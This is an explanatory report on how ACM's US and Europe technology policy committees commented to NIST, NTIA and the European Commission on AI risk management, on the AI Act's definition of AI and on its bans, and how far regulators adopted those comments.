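# Comments of the Association for Computing Machinery to US and EU AI regulators

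## Who writes ACM's comments and which principles they draw on

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society of computer scientists, based in the United States with members around the world. It publishes research, runs conferences and gives the Turing Award, the best-known prize in the field. Compare the Cloud's *ACM Names Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO* (2026) puts ACM's membership at 110,000. ACM also advises governments. Agencies preparing a policy on artificial intelligence often publish a request for information or comment, which invites anyone interested to send written views by a deadline. Two committees of ACM volunteers answer these requests. The US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) writes to US government bodies, and the Europe Technology Policy Committee (Europe TPC) writes to the European Commission and other European authorities.

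### What the recipients can do with a comment

The bodies that receive these comments have very different powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce. It cannot license, inspect or fine an AI developer. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), first published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that companies may follow in full, in part or not at all. It gains force only when someone else makes it a condition, for instance in a contract or statute.

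The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also part of the Department of Commerce, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It can gather evidence and publish recommendations on AI, but these take effect only if Congress or other agencies act on them.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes binding laws, which the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments amend and adopt. The Commission then helps carry out the laws by writing guidelines and secondary rules. Under the AI Act, it also directly supervises providers of general-purpose AI models and can fine them. Wording that the Commission takes from a comment may therefore become a legal duty, whereas in a NIST document it would remain advice. Parliament and the Council can still remove that wording from a proposed law before adopting it.

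None of these bodies has to adopt what a commenter proposes. NIST's and NTIA's requests for input on AI were not formal rulemakings, so the two agencies did not have to answer commenters point by point. This makes it hard to trace what became of a particular proposal.

### From an agency's request to a filed comment

Most of the work happens in subcommittees. Larry Medsker, then the committee's chair, counted about 200 USTPC members and eight subcommittees in *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (Medsker, 2024). The subcommittees cover accessibility, AI and algorithms, digital governance, intellectual property, law, privacy, security and voting. Members meet online about once a quarter and otherwise discuss drafts by mailing list. In the year to June 2024 they issued eleven papers, seven of them on AI. Nine of the eleven went to federal bodies as consultation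 responses or letters.

According to ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), the subcommittee for the subject writes a draft, the wider committee reviews it and returns feedback, and the Executive Committee and ACM's management give final approval. The US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) then files the approved text with the agency and publishes it on ACM's website. Any ACM member in good standing may join a subcommittee as a non-voting general member if the chair agrees. The Executive Committee consists of the chair, the vice chair, the previous chair, two members-at-large and, by virtue of their posts, ACM's president, chief executive, chief operating officer and policy director.

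Medsker adds a rule that a position reflects the analysis of USTPC and not necessarily that of ACM. This seems slightly at odds with the requirement that ACM's management approve every text. Most likely, management can stop a paper but does not vouch for the society's agreement with it. "ACM's comments" is therefore shorthand for the views of a small group of volunteer specialists. The committee's 200 members are well under one percent of the more than 50,000 US members ACM had in 2021, and the committee does not poll the rest.

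Europe TPC works in a similar way. Hankin's (2024) *ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee Activity Report July 2023-June 2024* listed 14 voting members and 166 non-voting general members, most of whom joined after the committee's first open call to ACM members in Europe. Its subcommittees covered AI, autonomous systems, climate change and data science. The voting members came from the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, so the committee extends beyond the EU, and it also responds to British consultations.

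Hankin, who chaired the committee that year, also reports that Europe TPC pays a part-time consultant to promote its papers and keep up contacts with EU policymakers. It has a seat on the program committee of the European Internet Forum, where it can talk directly to members of the European Parliament. By the committee's own account, it had one concrete success when the Commission's Science Advice Mechanism agreed to add the explainability of AI to a major policy document that had left it out.

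Both committees present themselves as nonpartisan sources of expertise. ACM describes USTPC's work as "entirely non-partisan and apolitical" and says the committee educates and informs Congress, the administration and the courts. An article on the 2017 principles in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, claimed that USTPC, then called USACM, was independent of product vendors and other vested interests. These claims about party and money are compatible with strong views on policy. In May 2024, for example, USTPC supported mandatory rules on digital accessibility. The committees use their comments to ask officials to do particular things, and in that sense the comments are advocacy.

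### Who leads the committees

ACM's president appoints the chair and vice chair of USTPC in odd-numbered years. ACM records Medsker's term as 2023 to 2025, so the next appointment fell to Yannis Ioannidis, then ACM's president. Elisa Bertino, a computer scientist at Purdue University who works on security and privacy, succeeded Ioannidis on July 1, 2026 for two years, according to Knowledgespeak's *ACM elects Elisa Bertino as President, announces new leadership team* (2026). She is therefore due to make the 2027 appointment. For Europe TPC, ACM named Michel Beaudouin-Lafon of Université Paris-Saclay as Hankin's successor. Crick, ACM's new secretary and treasurer, served on Europe TPC from 2020 to 2024, according to *New role* (Crick, 2026).

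Jeanna Matthews, a professor at Clarkson University in New York State, is probably the most important person behind ACM's comments on AI. She led or co-led USTPC's subcommittee on AI and algorithms from 2019 to 2025, and ACM lists her as 2025–2026 co-chair of the Technology Policy Council, the body above both committees. Clarkson University (2022) reported that in December 2022 she was also on the NIST team developing the AI RMF. Where the framework matches a USTPC comment, the match could therefore come from the comment itself, from Matthews's work on the team, or simply from agreement among specialists.

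### The seven principles of 2017

In their comments, the committees refer agencies to ACM's Code of Ethics and to a series of short statements of principle. The earliest of these on algorithms is the *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, which the US committee approved in January 2017 and the European committee in May. USTPC attached it to ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), a one-page letter that mostly recommends reading the Code and the statement. In March 2022, it attached the same statement to a comment on the federal plan for AI research.

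The 2017 statement sets out seven principles for algorithms that make or inform decisions on matters such as credit, jobs, schooling and health care. Baeza-Yates and Matthews led the revision, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022), which both committees issued. It has nine principles, and most of the original seven have a recognisable successor among them.

| 2017 principle | Content | Nearest successor in 2022 |
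|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Owners, designers, builders and users should know what biases a system may have and what harm these can do | Minimizing harm |
| Access and redress | Regulators should encourage ways for people to question a decision that hurts them and to obtain a remedy | Contestability and auditability |
| Accountability | Institutions answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain them in detail | Accountability and responsibility |
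| Explanation | The committees encourage institutions to explain both the general procedure and the particular decision | Interpretability and explainability |
| Data provenance | Builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data and examine it for bias | Transparency |
| Auditability | Institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions, so that auditors can examine them when someone suspects harm | Contestability and auditability |
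| Validation and testing | Institutions should test their models rigorously, routinely check them for discriminatory harm and preferably publish the results | Minimizing harm; transparency |

The principle of accountability is the most important. Under it, a bank that uses a machine-learned model to decide on loans is as responsible for a refusal as it would be if a loan officer had made it, because the bank chose to use the model. This holds even if the model combines hundreds of variables in a way that nobody at the bank can explain to the applicant. The bank cannot excuse itself by blaming the software or by saying that it does not understand the decision. The introduction to the statement says more generally that policymakers should hold institutions that use analytics to the same standards that apply where humans decide.

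The committees encouraged explanation but did not ask for a ban on decisions that nobody can explain. They listed reasons why explanation may fail: the algorithm may not lend itself to it, openness may be too expensive or give away trade secrets, and revealing the inputs may breach someone's privacy. Together, the two principles leave opaque systems lawful and place the risk of opacity on the institution that uses them, which can choose a simpler model if it doesn't want that risk.

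In practice, this requires someone to be able to show that a decision was wrong without knowing how the algorithm reached it, which is why records and tests matter so much in the statement. An auditor who cannot follow a bank's model can still compare refusal rates between groups of applicants, or rerun an application with one fact changed, provided the bank has kept the model and the data. The principle sets no penalty. It also makes only the institution that uses an algorithm responsible and does not cover the company that built it, which may be the only party able to fix a fault.

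### What the 2022 statement added

The 2017 principles mostly cover how institutions should use algorithms, assuming that they will use them. The 2022 statement starts with whether a system should exist at all. Under its new principle of legitimacy and competency, designers need explicit authorization, knowledge of the field in which the system will work, and a scientific basis for the system's purpose. Baeza-Yates and Matthews say that inferring personality from photographs of faces, for example, has no such basis, and conclude that nobody should deploy systems that do it. Three more principles without direct forerunners cover security and privacy, maintenance throughout a system's life, and environmental impact, including the carbon emissions from training and running a model.

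The wording on accountability also expanded, so that responsibility now covers the entire system as an organization deploys it in its own setting, not just the separate parts. When a fault is found, the organization should document how it will correct the fault and in what circumstances it would suspend or shut down the system. Under this wording, an organization can't excuse a failure by saying that each component worked as its maker promised. The statement does little to settle how an institution and its supplier should share the blame, and it leaves liability to law and public policy.

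Another addition is a ranking of systems by possible harm, with stricter transparency requirements at the higher levels. The top levels would include systems that can endanger life and systems used in hiring, housing, credit and the distribution of public resources. USTPC had used almost the same list of fields seven months earlier, in its comment on the federal research plan (ACM, 2022). So the comments and principles drew on each other, and a letter to one agency could serve as an early version of a general position.

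ACM's position on secrecy hardened between 2017 and 2022. In 2017 the committees accepted that privacy, trade secrets and the risk of people gaming a system could justify restricting data to qualified and authorized people. The 2022 text keeps that allowance but adds that such concerns do not justify limiting scrutiny by third parties. It says developers should give outside testers access and remove terms of service that discourage testers from publishing what they find. It also asks more of governments. It expresses doubt that market forces would lead companies to weigh risks to society against their own interests, and calls on policymakers to mandate audit trails and to require, "or at least encourage", impact assessments.

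The 2022 statement's scope matters for the later disputes over legal definitions. Baeza-Yates and Matthews define AI as systems that use machine learning or related methods, but they apply their recommendations to algorithmic systems in general, including those outside that definition. The principles therefore cover a benefits office that rejects claims using fixed written rules as well as one that uses a trained model.

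### The 2023 principles on generative AI

ChatGPT appeared six weeks after the 2022 statement, and ACM's Technology Policy Council then published *Principles for the Development, Deployment, and Use of Generative AI Technologies* on June 27, 2023. Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, sound or computer code. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), a post by the society's special interest group on AI, reproduces the introduction, in which the council warned of "significant or even catastrophic harm" and said existing safeguards were unlikely to be enough. Four of the principles were new, and they cover ownership, limits on use, people's control over their personal data, and the correction of errors.

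The council adapted four of the nine 2022 principles to the new technology: those on transparency, auditability and contestability, environmental impact, and security and privacy. It left the other five unchanged, including the one on accountability.

The council came closest to directly calling for regulation in its principle on limits of use. Matthews, one of the authors, explained the reasoning in BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023). Someone who asks ChatGPT for a poem, or for smoother prose on a subject they know well, can check the result and takes little risk. The authors wanted US regulation for certain high-risk uses, where a mistake can hurt people.

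## Comments to NIST, NTIA and other US agencies

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce guidance on managing the risks of AI. NIST published a request for information in summer 2021, a concept paper on December 13, 2021, a first full draft on March 17, 2022, and a second draft later. It published the resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. ACM members responded to the request, the concept paper and the first draft.

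### The two submissions of 2021

In the letter ACM sent on August 19, 2021, USTPC referred NIST to the Code of Ethics and the 2017 principles but made no specific requests. It said it fully agreed with how NIST had framed the task. NIST had written that ethical values have no objective standard, because they depend on the norms and laws of particular societies, but that people widely agree on the need for trustworthy AI. USTPC did not discuss how to turn principles into guidance, such as guidance on which systems need an audit trail.

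NIST invited USTPC to find members to review the concept paper. Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues (2021) replied as individuals in *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*. Six of the seven signatories listed a role in USTPC, and the seventh listed only academic and research posts. USTPC later described the document as personal comments, so it is not an ACM position.

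The signatories doubted that a voluntary framework alone would create trust in AI. They asked NIST to define "system integrity levels" and specify more risk management at the higher levels. Applications that put lives at risk would come first, followed by regulated areas such as hiring, credit and housing. At these levels they wanted more prescriptive standards and stronger requirements for testing, audit support, records of where data came from, and redress. All four requirements correspond to principles in the 2017 statement.

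The signatories also raised problems that a ranking of systems would not solve. Some harm builds up slowly. A media recommender, for example, may have little effect on any one day but still polarize a person's beliefs over several years. Developers also reuse training data and models made for other purposes, so nobody may feel responsible for checking whether these suit the new use. The signatories asked NIST to address the validation of acquired components and to encourage outsiders to test systems already in use. The committee's official comments a few months later left these points out.

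### What USTPC asked for in 2022

The ACM US Technology Policy Committee (2022) gave its full position in its response to the March 2022 draft. The response lists Matthews, Baeza-Yates and Stuart Shapiro, a former USTPC chair, as principal authors.

Its central request was to rank risks in tiers, because different risks call for different responses. Danger to human life would presumably go in the top tier, and risks in hiring, credit, housing and the allocation of public resources might go in the second. Safeguards would also depend on how many people a system reaches, so one with a million customers or users would need more than one with a thousand.

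NIST would then recommend specific activities for each tier. USTPC wanted these to include verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and works for its intended purpose. In the highest tiers, an independent party would do this checking. Organizations would also track where their data came from, support audits when someone suspects harm, and give people a way to question decisions and obtain redress.

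USTPC especially recommended algorithmic impact assessments, which start from a system's effects on individuals and society. Risk assessments usually start from the risks that developers and deployers perceive, such as a lawsuit or a failed product. USTPC wanted the people who might suffer the effects of a system to take part from design through maintenance.

Since NIST cannot enforce anything, the committee proposed that deployers argue which tier applied to their system and disclose which of the recommended conditions they had and had not met. Customers, journalists and competitors could then check these claims. However, deployers would be choosing their own tier, and companies with a lot to hide would have little reason to take part.

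Two further requests concerned what the framework should cover and when it should apply. NIST's draft confined AI to processes that learn from data. USTPC asked for a definition that also included automated decision-making systems built on written rules, because a closed system poses similar risks either way. A narrow definition might also let a vendor escape the guidance by replacing a trained model with a long list of rules. (The same boundary caused a dispute in Europe over statistical methods.)

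USTPC also wanted organizations to decide early whether to build a system at all. It read the draft as requiring a team to develop and assess a system before concluding that the system should not be built, which it called a "chicken and egg" problem. It argued that a society's values may rule out a use from the outset, leaving no risk to manage. A school, for example, might refuse to score its pupils' emotions however accurate the software was. USTPC therefore treated this ethical judgment as separate from risk assessment.

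### The argument about market forces

The ACM US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) concluded that market forces "may often be insufficient" to manage the risks that decision-making systems pose to people outside the organizations that use them. It reasoned that organizations often buy or build these systems to make their own decisions more efficiently, and that managing the risks to others costs money and slows them down. The organization keeps the savings, while much of the harm from a wrong decision falls on the applicant, tenant or patient.

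The committee also argued that people affected by algorithmic systems cannot inspect them, just as a shopper cannot test a tin of food for bacteria and a patient cannot run a clinical trial. Governments set safety standards for food and drugs for this reason, and USTPC concluded that government action may be necessary to establish standards for algorithmic systems and potentially to enforce them. The December 2021 signatories had said more firmly that government action was needed.

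The analogy is helpful but imperfect. Someone who gets ill from a brand of food can stop buying it, which gives the producer some reason to be careful. A rejected job applicant did not buy the screening software and often does not know which software the employer used. In this respect, the market protects applicants less than shoppers. But food inspectors have established tests, while NIST acknowledges that specialists have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, so a government standard could measure the wrong thing. Existing law, which the argument barely covers, already lets applicants sue an employer over discrimination, although they may struggle to get the evidence.

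The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), a comment on the same draft, took nearly the opposite position on who should set the standard. The Chamber, which represents American businesses, welcomed letting each organization define its own risk thresholds. It argued that AI policy was still developing and that NIST should leave organizations free to adopt whatever standards emerged. It also asked NIST to state that companies may do audits internally, since audits varied in quality and the technical standards for them were unfinished.

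The Chamber's point about audits was a fair objection to USTPC's request for independent verification, because a certificate from an outside auditor with no agreed method may give false assurance. But the Chamber did not answer the argument about who bears the harm. A company that sets its own threshold for hiring errors decides how much risk applicants bear. The Chamber also wanted NIST to treat people inside these organizations as the framework's audience, which would leave applicants with little say in that decision.

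### A hiring system with a million users

Suppose a company sells software to a few hundred employers, who use it to rank a million job applicants a year. USTPC wrote of "customers or users", but its stated concern was the scope of a system's impact, so it makes more sense to count the applicants.

Under USTPC's scheme, the company would first decide whether to build the product. USTPC wanted this decision to rest on scientific as well as legal and ethical assessments, so the company could drop a plan to infer personality from applicants' faces at this stage if it found no scientific basis for it. Software that ranks applicants by their work history would also fall within the scheme, whether it had learned from past hiring decisions or followed rules that a personnel department wrote.

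The software would fall in the second tier because it is used for hiring. The company would test whether a high rank predicts good work and whether the ranking unfairly disadvantages groups such as people returning from a career break. It would document the origin of its training data, keep records for auditors, and work with employers to give rejected applicants a way to question the result. An impact assessment would also cover the effects of hundreds of employers using the same software, since one bad rule could shut a person out of a whole occupation. Each employer, as a deployer, would state which tier it thought applied and which conditions it had failed to meet.

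It is less clear whether the software would need independent testing. USTPC reserved independent verification for "the highest risk tiers" but did not say whether these included the second tier. It also did not say whether a million applicants would move the software into the top tier or only call for more safeguards within the second.

Two weeks before NIST's draft appeared, the committee had taken a clearer position in its comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the federal plan for AI research. Matthews (2022), writing as lead author for USTPC in *Comments in Response to RFI*, said that hiring, housing and credit systems should meet the same high standards as systems affecting life and liberty, including independent verification, audit trails and analysis of past failures. USTPC did not explain why it ranked hiring systems one step lower in its comments to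 NIST.

In the White House letter, Matthews also wrote that the rigor applied to a system should depend on its impact, not on the complexity of its algorithm or the size or nature of the company behind it. A start-up selling a simple scoring formula for job applicants would therefore face the same tests as a large company selling a neural network for the same purpose. The NIST comments do not include this argument. The letter also called for more research on how to design accountable systems, because they are difficult to build.

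### What NIST published in version 1.0

The final framework has four functions. Govern covers setting policies and assigning responsibilities, Map covers a system's context and possible effects, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what to do about the risks. Each function lists desired outcomes, and organizations may choose which to pursue.

| USTPC's request in 2022 | AI RMF 1.0 |
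|---|---|
| Fixed risk tiers | No fixed tiers. Organizations set their own risk tolerance, but possible serious injury or death calls for the most urgent attention |
| Specific activities for each tier | Testing, feedback and appeals appear as general outcomes, without a list for each level of risk |
| Independent verification in the highest tiers | Regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers |
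| Algorithmic impact assessments | Organizations describe the impacts on individuals, groups and society, in whatever form they choose |
| Disclosure of the tier and of conditions met or missed | Organizations document the remaining risks to buyers and end users, with no public statement of conditions met |
| A definition that includes rule-based systems | The definition does not require a system to learn from data |
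| An early decision on whether to build | An initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy |

The definition and the early decision are the closest matches. NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for given objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A rule-based hiring filter fits that description, but NIST does not expressly mention rule-based systems, and its appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software deals largely with training data and trained models. NIST credits the definition to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and to an international technical standard, so a wish to match international wording explains the change at least as well as USTPC's comment does.

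The go/no-go decision follows the Map function, so a team can make it before designing anything. NIST also tells organizations to consider alternatives that do not use AI. These provisions address USTPC's complaint about timing, but only part of its complaint about values. NIST bases the decision to commission or deploy a system on an assessment of its trustworthiness, risks, impacts, costs and benefits. USTPC wanted organizations to be able to reject a use on ethical grounds before weighing any of these.

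NIST probably left out fixed tiers because they conflicted with its initial decision to make the framework voluntary, non-prescriptive and suitable for any AI technology under any legal system. A ranked list of uses with recommended activities would have been hard to fit to every technology and legal system. The concept paper had included "tiers", but Baeza-Yates and colleagues told NIST they were unsure what it meant by them, and version 1.0 does not include them.

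Version 1.0 does keep "profiles", which adapt the framework to a particular setting. NIST's examples are profiles for hiring and fair housing, both of which USTPC had put in its second tier. A hiring profile could contain the detailed list of activities that USTPC wanted, but NIST prescribes no template for profiles and doesn't require companies to use them. The company in the example above could follow version 1.0 by setting its own tolerance for errors and asking a colleague from another team to assess the software. It would not have to tell applicants anything about the result.

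How much USTPC influenced the parts that do match is hard to tell. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about 90 entries, including two from USTPC and others from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the job site Indeed. USTPC may also have influenced NIST through Matthews's work on the NIST team.

Some changes also suited commenters who otherwise disagreed. The draft sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. USTPC thought NIST had put some of them, such as transparency, in the wrong group, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the focus on these characteristics could obscure the specific risks of a system. In version 1.0, NIST treats all of them as socio-technical, meaning they depend on people and institutions as well as on the technology. Either comment could have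 prompted this change, but NIST could also have made it for other reasons. NIST also gave considerable space to the risks of third-party data and models, which the signatories of December 2021 had raised but the committee had not.

NIST plans a formal review of the framework by 2028 and appears not to have published a revised edition as of December 2026. Meanwhile, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. That framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers (OCC, 2026). Nothing connects it to ACM's comments, but it introduces a similar idea at an agency that, unlike NIST, supervises the companies concerned.

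### NTIA's inquiry into accountability

Three months after NIST released version 1.0 of its framework, NTIA asked how outsiders could get reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. Its request appeared in the Federal Register (2023) on April 13, with comments due June 12. NTIA took its description of trustworthy AI from NIST's framework and asked about audits, certification and other ways to hold companies to it. No text of a USTPC comment in this docket has been found, so it is unknown whether or how the committee answered NTIA's questions.

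Chilson and Rinehart's *Public interest comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* disputed the view of markets that USTPC had put to NIST. It argued that markets had held software accountable for decades and would do the same for AI. This is plausible where the buyer also suffers from the faults, since a company whose accounting software makes mistakes will look for another supplier. It is much less plausible for job applicants, who did not choose the hiring software and cannot replace it.

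NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals. Of the roughly 175 comments from institutions, about 48 percent came from industry, 37 percent from nonprofit advocacy groups, and 15 percent from academic and other research organizations. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) reported significant agreement that accountability measures should depend on the level of risk. It also discussed government requirements for independent evaluation and, in some cases, certification before release. These ideas resemble USTPC's requests to NIST, but the report's overview does not mention ACM, and many commenters held similar views.

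NTIA's view of disclosure also exposes a weakness in USTPC's proposal to NIST. NTIA concluded that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable, because the effect of disclosure depends on liability rules, regulation and whether customers can use the information. For example, an employer might disclose that no independent party had tested its hiring software. That would help a rejected applicant only if a court or regulator could act on the disclosure, or if enough people refused to apply that the employer had to change the software.

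## Comments on the EU AI Act: what counts as AI, what is high-risk and what is banned

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. A company's duties under it depend on whether its product counts as an AI system and, if so, on how much harm the product could do. The Act also bans a few practices. Europe TPC commented on the proposal on 5 August 2021. In December 2024 it answered a Commission survey on how to interpret the definition of AI and the bans.

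### A more precise ranking of risks

In 2021 the committee supported regulation in proportion to risk but asked for a more precise hierarchy of risks in Articles 6 and 7. Article 6 classed AI systems as high-risk if they were products, or safety components of products, that already needed outside safety checks, such as medical devices. It also classed as high-risk every use listed in Annex III, which covered areas such as hiring, education and credit. The proposal did not separate minor uses on the list from serious ones, so an AI tool that put job applicants' CVs into a standard format could arguably have carried the same duties as one that chose whom to interview.

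The adopted Act has four levels of risk, which Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

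Under a new exemption in Article 6(3), a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The high-risk duties would now probably not apply to the CV formatter, but they would apply to the tool that chooses interviewees.

The exemption makes the lower boundary of the high-risk level more precise, which partly meets the committee's request. The Act still has no ranking within that level, so it has nothing like the tiers that USTPC proposed to NIST. Parliament and the Council each drafted a version of the exemption during their negotiations, and no evidence links either version to ACM.

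The committee also wanted a way to add new categories of high-risk system, and the Ada Lovelace Institute called for the same in *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI*. Article 7 of the adopted Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the annex's eight areas. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover a serious risk in any other field. The Commission must review the list every year, which should at least alert them to such gaps.

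The committee also commented on Article 10, which covers data. The proposal required the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be free of errors and complete. Few developers could have met this requirement if it were read literally, because large data sets almost always contain mistakes. The adopted wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. The short summary above the article on the European Commission's web page, *Article 10*, omits this qualification and still uses the phrase "free of errors".

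### How the definition changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI largely by technique. According to the wording quoted by Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, software counted as AI if its makers had used a method listed in Annex I and it could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Annex I included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches.

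Business groups objected to the statistical approaches in particular. ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), from a Polish employers' association and its co-signatories, pointed out that most software companies use statistical methods. Bitkom (2021) had asked the Commission to delete statistical approaches from the list. CIPL (2021), a think tank on data policy, warned that the list would capture much of modern software. They had a point, because a shop that forecasts next month's sales by fitting a trend line to last year's is using a statistical method to make a prediction.

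The adopted Act has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some level of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes simpler traditional software and systems that only carry out rules written by people. Neither the definition nor the recital mentions statistical methods.

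Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, favours a broad definition that focuses on systems that make predictions, recommendations and decisions, and that can be changed only through the legislative process. The last point is a fair criticism of the 2021 proposal, which would have let the Commission revise the list of techniques itself. It is also relevant to guidelines, because the Commission can narrow a definition in practice by how it explains that definition.

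### What Europe TPC wanted clarified

The Commission launched its survey on 13 November 2024 to prepare guidelines on the Act's definition of AI and its bans. The survey split the definition into seven elements and asked respondents to rate from 1 to 10 how much each needed clarifying. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee responded in December with *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024). The committee had used the same title for its answers of 15 November on the Act's scientific panel and 27 November on the Code of Practice.

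| Element of the definition | Europe TPC's score |
|---|---|
| Varying levels of autonomy | 10 |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | 10 |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | 8 |
| May adapt after deployment | 7 |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | 7 |
| Machine-based system | 1 |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | 1 |

The committee did not explain each score. The low score for "machine-based" makes sense because all software runs on a machine, so the phrase excludes none of it. Inference matters most, and in the survey the Commission called it a key distinguishing characteristic. It considered autonomy less important and said that a system's level of autonomy does not decide whether it is AI. Others also disagreed about how to interpret autonomy. CAIDP Europe, a policy group that answered the same consultation, wanted the Commission to recognise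 that even systems with zero autonomy fall under the Act.

In its written explanation, the committee asked which internal component turns software into an AI system. It worried that the definition could cover automated security scanners and refactoring tools, which restructure code without changing what it does. Industry had raised a similar objection in 2021. Recital 12 probably excludes a tool that only applies rules its engineers wrote, but a scanner that has learned from past flaws may well be covered. The committee therefore asked for examples of systems that meet the definition and systems that don't. It did not object to excluding systems that only follow rules written by people, although USTPC had asked NIST for a definition that included rule-based systems.

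### Credit scoring and the limits of "simple"

The committee mainly argued that a system should not be exempt from the Act just because it uses a simpler technique, such as a statistical model. It accepted that statistical and deep learning models can differ in how easy they are to explain or reproduce. But it said these differences depend on how someone builds the system, and that risk comes from what people use a model for.

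Its example was credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk. Suppose a bank uses logistic regression to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. Its software fits a formula to past loans and gets the score *z* = −3 + 0.9*m* + 2*d*, where *m* is the number of recent missed payments and *d* is debt as a share of yearly income. It then converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For someone with two missed payments and debts of half a year's income, *z* is −0.2 and the probability is about 45 percent. If the bank refuses anyone above 20 percent, a clerk can tell this applicant that the missed payments led to the refusal, because without them the probability would be about 12 percent.

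Next, the bank fits fifty regressions, each to a different sample of past borrowers, and averages their estimates, which makes the model an ensemble. Each regression is as simple as before, but explaining a refusal now involves fifty sets of weights.

The bank could also build one ensemble from repayment records, another from bank-account data and a third from job histories, then feed the three averages into a final regression. This ensemble of ensembles has the same mathematical form as a small neural network, in which a layer of simple units feeds a final unit, although the bank has fitted the parts separately. Almost everyone accepts that a neural network is AI, but the bank has used only logistic regression.

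The committee said it was unclear how complex such a system must be before it no longer counts as "statistical methods". The example suggests that there is no natural cutoff. A limit on the number of regressions would be arbitrary, and a bank could design its system to stay just below it. The applicant is denied the same loan in all three cases. The committee added that lenders widely use random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees and can perform as well as or better than logistic regression.

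The argument has two weaknesses. The committee asked the Commission to reconsider the "current exception" for statistical methods, but the Act contained no such exception. The Commission had only said that these methods had raised questions. The committee also wrote that the Act's definition classifies systems by risk. The definition depends on what a system does technically, and the Act sorts AI systems into risk levels only afterwards.

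But this order makes the committee's concern more serious, because software that doesn't meet the technical definition is never assessed for risk, even if it decides who gets a mortgage. A broad definition would add little work for the shop with its sales forecast, since the Act places few duties on low-risk AI. The business groups would reply that Annex III is broad as well, so ordinary software used in hiring or lending would face heavy duties. Rewarding a bank that chooses a model its clerks can explain also has some merit. But a single regression fitted to biased lending records will repeat the bias, and data checks and human oversight are as useful there as with a neural network.

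The Commission's guidelines on the definition, published on 6 February 2025, exclude systems that serve to improve or approximate long-established optimisation methods, such as linear and logistic regression. The Commission's reason is that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. A bank could read this as an exemption for its single regression, but a regulator could answer that a credit score is meant to predict how a person will behave, not to speed up a calculation. The guidelines do not specify when a combination of regressions becomes AI. On this issue the Commission departed from the committee's request, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

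### The bans

The number of bans rose from four in the 2021 proposal to eight in the 2024 Act. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now, along with several EU bodies, with an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the negotiations. The proposed ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities, according to slides published by the Council of the European Union, but the adopted ban also covers companies.

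| Practice banned in the 2024 Act | In the 2021 proposal | Europe TPC's answer in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation or deception | Yes, for subliminal techniques | Define "reasonably likely" harm; examples of bots and deepfakes |
| Harmful exploitation of age, disability or social and economic situation | Yes, in narrower form | Define "reasonably likely" harm; examples of hiring tools and social networks |
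| Social scoring | Yes, for public authorities | General requests only |
| Predicting crime by individuals from profiling or personality alone | No | Limit what "support" for human assessment can mean |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images for recognition databases | No | General requests only |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | No | General requests only |
| Biometric categorisation by traits such as race or religion | No | General requests only |
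| Real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement | Yes | Request for examples only |

The committee made two general requests, one for real-world examples of what falls inside and outside each category, and one for a statement that risk depends on the model, the system and the use together. The second request came from its comments on the Code of Practice.

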